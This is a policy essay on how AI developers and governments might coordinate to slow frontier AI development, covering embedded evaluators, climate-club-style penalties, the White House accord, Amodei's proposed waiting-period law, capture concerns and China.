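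Embedded evaluators are a better test, because outsiders could watch the idea spread. Altman matched Anthropic's promise the same day, and 17 days later six companies including Meta agreed at the White House to have outside auditors. But the practice got weaker as it spread. OpenAI gave its assessors narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic, and the White House accord doesn't require employee-like access. It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example contributed, since the Hugging Face breach had already given every company a reason to want outside checks.

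Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, which makes other companies race too. Amodei admits that although a company in the lead can do more to raise the others' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also concedes that a company that is behind can still set an example, though with less influence. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could set its example from second place, and he considers its standards "woefully inadequate" anyway.

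Whether leading is worthwhile depends on how much influence it adds and how much it speeds everyone up, and Amodei estimates neither. He says that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. That may be true, but it is evidence of Anthropic's own conduct, and the strategy depends on how its rivals respond.

On 30 November Anthropic offered a more demanding example. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists the steps, which Amodei calls experiments. Whenever Anthropic trains a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help improve later ones. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, stopped general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and begun moving more than 100 technical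 staff to safety and security work. Its shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading, which proves little but suggests that investors did not panic at the idea of slowing down.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that waits of 14 days would gain little time. If six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its rivals do, which no leading developer has tried. Supporters call this position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Stopping would signal far more convincingly that the danger is real. But Anthropic would also lose many of the recruits and customers through which it now influences its rivals, so stopping would have to work by alarming governments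 and the public instead.

### Making refusal expensive

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to deal with countries that benefit from others' cuts in pollution without making their own. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution. The tariff is meant to make joining cheaper than staying out.

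Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no club lasted. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all 15. Clubs with higher carbon prices needed larger tariffs, and at $100 a tonne even a 10% tariff, the highest in the study, could not bring everyone in.

A small tariff slightly benefits the importing country, because foreign sellers lower their prices to stay competitive. This partly answers Barrett's worry that nobody will believe a threat to impose penalties that hurt those who impose them. But the result depends on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs of their own.

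The same approach could work among the five developers in the earlier example, where each loses 2.5 by slowing but provides a benefit of 1 to everyone. That coalition stopped growing at three members. Suppose each member can now take 0.6 from every outsider at no expense to itself:

| Members so far | Penalty on an outsider | Outsider's payoff if it stays out | Outsider's payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
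| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Once three developers have joined, the fourth and then the fifth do better by joining too. But if every member had to slow twice as much, doubling both the losses and the benefits, an outsider would save 3 by staying out. Even four members could take only 2.4 from the outsider, so the last developer would not join.

The 0.6 could also be a reward that only members receive, since an outsider compares the same two totals either way. Safety research is an awkward reward, though, because withholding it from a careless developer endangers everyone. Something that mainly affects profits would be better:

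| Penalty for staying out | Who could impose it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced chips | Chip makers, or governments through licences | Chip makers lose sales |
| No rented computing | Cloud providers | The largest developers own data centres |
| Expensive insurance | Insurers, if a law required cover | No insurer could pay for the worst disasters |
| No public contracts | Governments | Many developers earn most of their money elsewhere |

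AI developers have little power to impose these penalties themselves. Google makes chips and rents out computing, but if several rivals agreed to cut off a competitor, they would risk another antitrust case. Nvidia could hurt almost any developer by refusing to sell it chips. But unlike a country that charges a tariff, Nvidia would lose money by doing so, and its chief executive opposes a general slowdown. Meta can finance its own data centres, so cloud providers have little leverage over it.

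The advantage of compulsory insurance over the other options is that the insurer would judge the danger. A chief executive who thought a disaster very unlikely would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate, and could lower the premium by accepting evaluators or a slower pace. But only a government could make insurance compulsory, withhold government contracts or require licences for chips, so a club of AI developers would need the support of at least one government.

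American controls on chip exports to China show that such a penalty is possible, but they differ from Nordhaus's tariff because a Chinese developer can't escape them by agreeing to slow down. To make the controls an incentive to join, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for restraint it could verify.

### What Meta and Nvidia did sign

Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang reject an industry-wide slowdown, yet on 29 September both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outsider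 checks them again. An independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has more members than Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but it asks for different and lighter things:

| | September call | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
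| Outside checks | Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Pace | Limits for companies to agree on later | No limit |
| Binding force | Anthropic bound itself to admit evaluators | Voluntary |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei said it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

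The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim" to convene the board committee. There is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any model.

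These checks may still be useful to a coalition coordinating on the pace of AI development, because it would be easier to expand the role of an auditor already working at Meta than to persuade Meta to admit one. But under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's safety controls work, so a company with excellent controls could pass no matter how fast it was developing AI.

The administration has issued more threats than requirements. It created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification of incidents and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that they are also building a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But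 they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. They have 120 days from that meeting, until 12 February, to decide how the government should handle AI.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had a similar body for decades. Now called FINRA, it can fine or expel its members, and the law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to belong. An AI body with the same powers and compulsory membership could bring in unwilling developers. If companies were free to leave, it would have much the same members as the accord and no more power over them.

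### Amodei's proposals for a law

A law would bind Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed. Amodei had already written in June that transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs were "not enough". The November essay proposes five requirements for companies at or near the frontier.

Each company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic now does voluntarily.

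The fourth requirement is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The fifth requirement would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

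The waiting period would be easier to check than most ways of limiting pace. An evaluator would only have to establish whether a company had used a particular model for a particular kind of work before a certain date, rather than measure how fast the company was progressing. Disputes would remain over which models are "significantly" better and over safety research that also makes models more capable.

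Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time the wait would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
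| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, two weeks is far less than Häggström's 84 days, because he assumed that nothing would advance during each wait. In practice, a company could continue its research with the previous model. The same forecasts suggest that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if its other research continued, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

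Lifland supports the first three requirements and the government's power to block models, but doubts that officials could avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing risk is still crude. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. The long dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace suggests he is right to expect trouble with thresholds.

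OpenAI's leaders called for government rules on the same day as Amodei, saying that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind asked for strict limits that day too. On this view, the government sets the pace for everyone, so instead of persuading Meta, companies have to persuade a president who has resisted new safety rules and told the industry to police itself.

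### Whose rules would they be?

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. He had gone further in September, when he suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The charge of capture fits some parts of the plan better than others. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would mostly burden its competitors. But the waiting period would restrict whoever had the best model. A company that was catching up might not have to wait, since its new model would be no better than those already in use. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, whereas a company that wanted to write its own rules would probably ask for the opposite.

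OpenAI's earlier proposal is more worrying. This framework for governing frontier AI, published in June, included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. If Congress passed such a plan as written, companies would be free of state rules well before anyone could enforce the federal ones.

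Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but still thinks that an industry should not design its own regulation, because companies choose rules that suit them and revise the ones that get in their way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is a good example. Karpf would rather see bodies that already have legal authority, such as the Federal Trade Commission, use that authority more aggressively.

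Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud. Making evaluators compulsory, as Amodei now proposes, would give them the legal backing that Karpf said in September they lacked, but it would not settle who pays them. If a regulator collected a levy from developers and used it to pay evaluators, a company could at least not choose a cheap or friendly one.

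Anthropic's motives for writing a rule, whether selfish or public-spirited, don't determine whether the rule makes AI safer. But unwilling developers are more likely to resist rules that their competitors wrote, and a legislature can claim an authority over Meta that Anthropic can't. A coalition that wants a law would probably do better to ask for it with several rivals and outside critics than to publish a plan under one chief executive's name.

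### The objection about China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei replies that the United States has a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions, though he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. He adds that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He wants tighter export controls and supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

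Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would use up about two months of that lead before AI research became fully automated. That seems acceptable if the lead is six months or more, but not if it is the two or three months that Artificial Analysis's scores suggested in the summer. The law could allow for a short lead by letting the agency shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, though companies would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress.

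Lifland thinks this approach asks too little. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years of slower development, which no American lead could cover. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he believes developers can build AI safely with a more modest slowdown. Much of their disagreement is about how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

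The two governments have taken one small step. In September, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could help contain an accident, and it gives officials on both sides some practice in sharing uncomfortable information.
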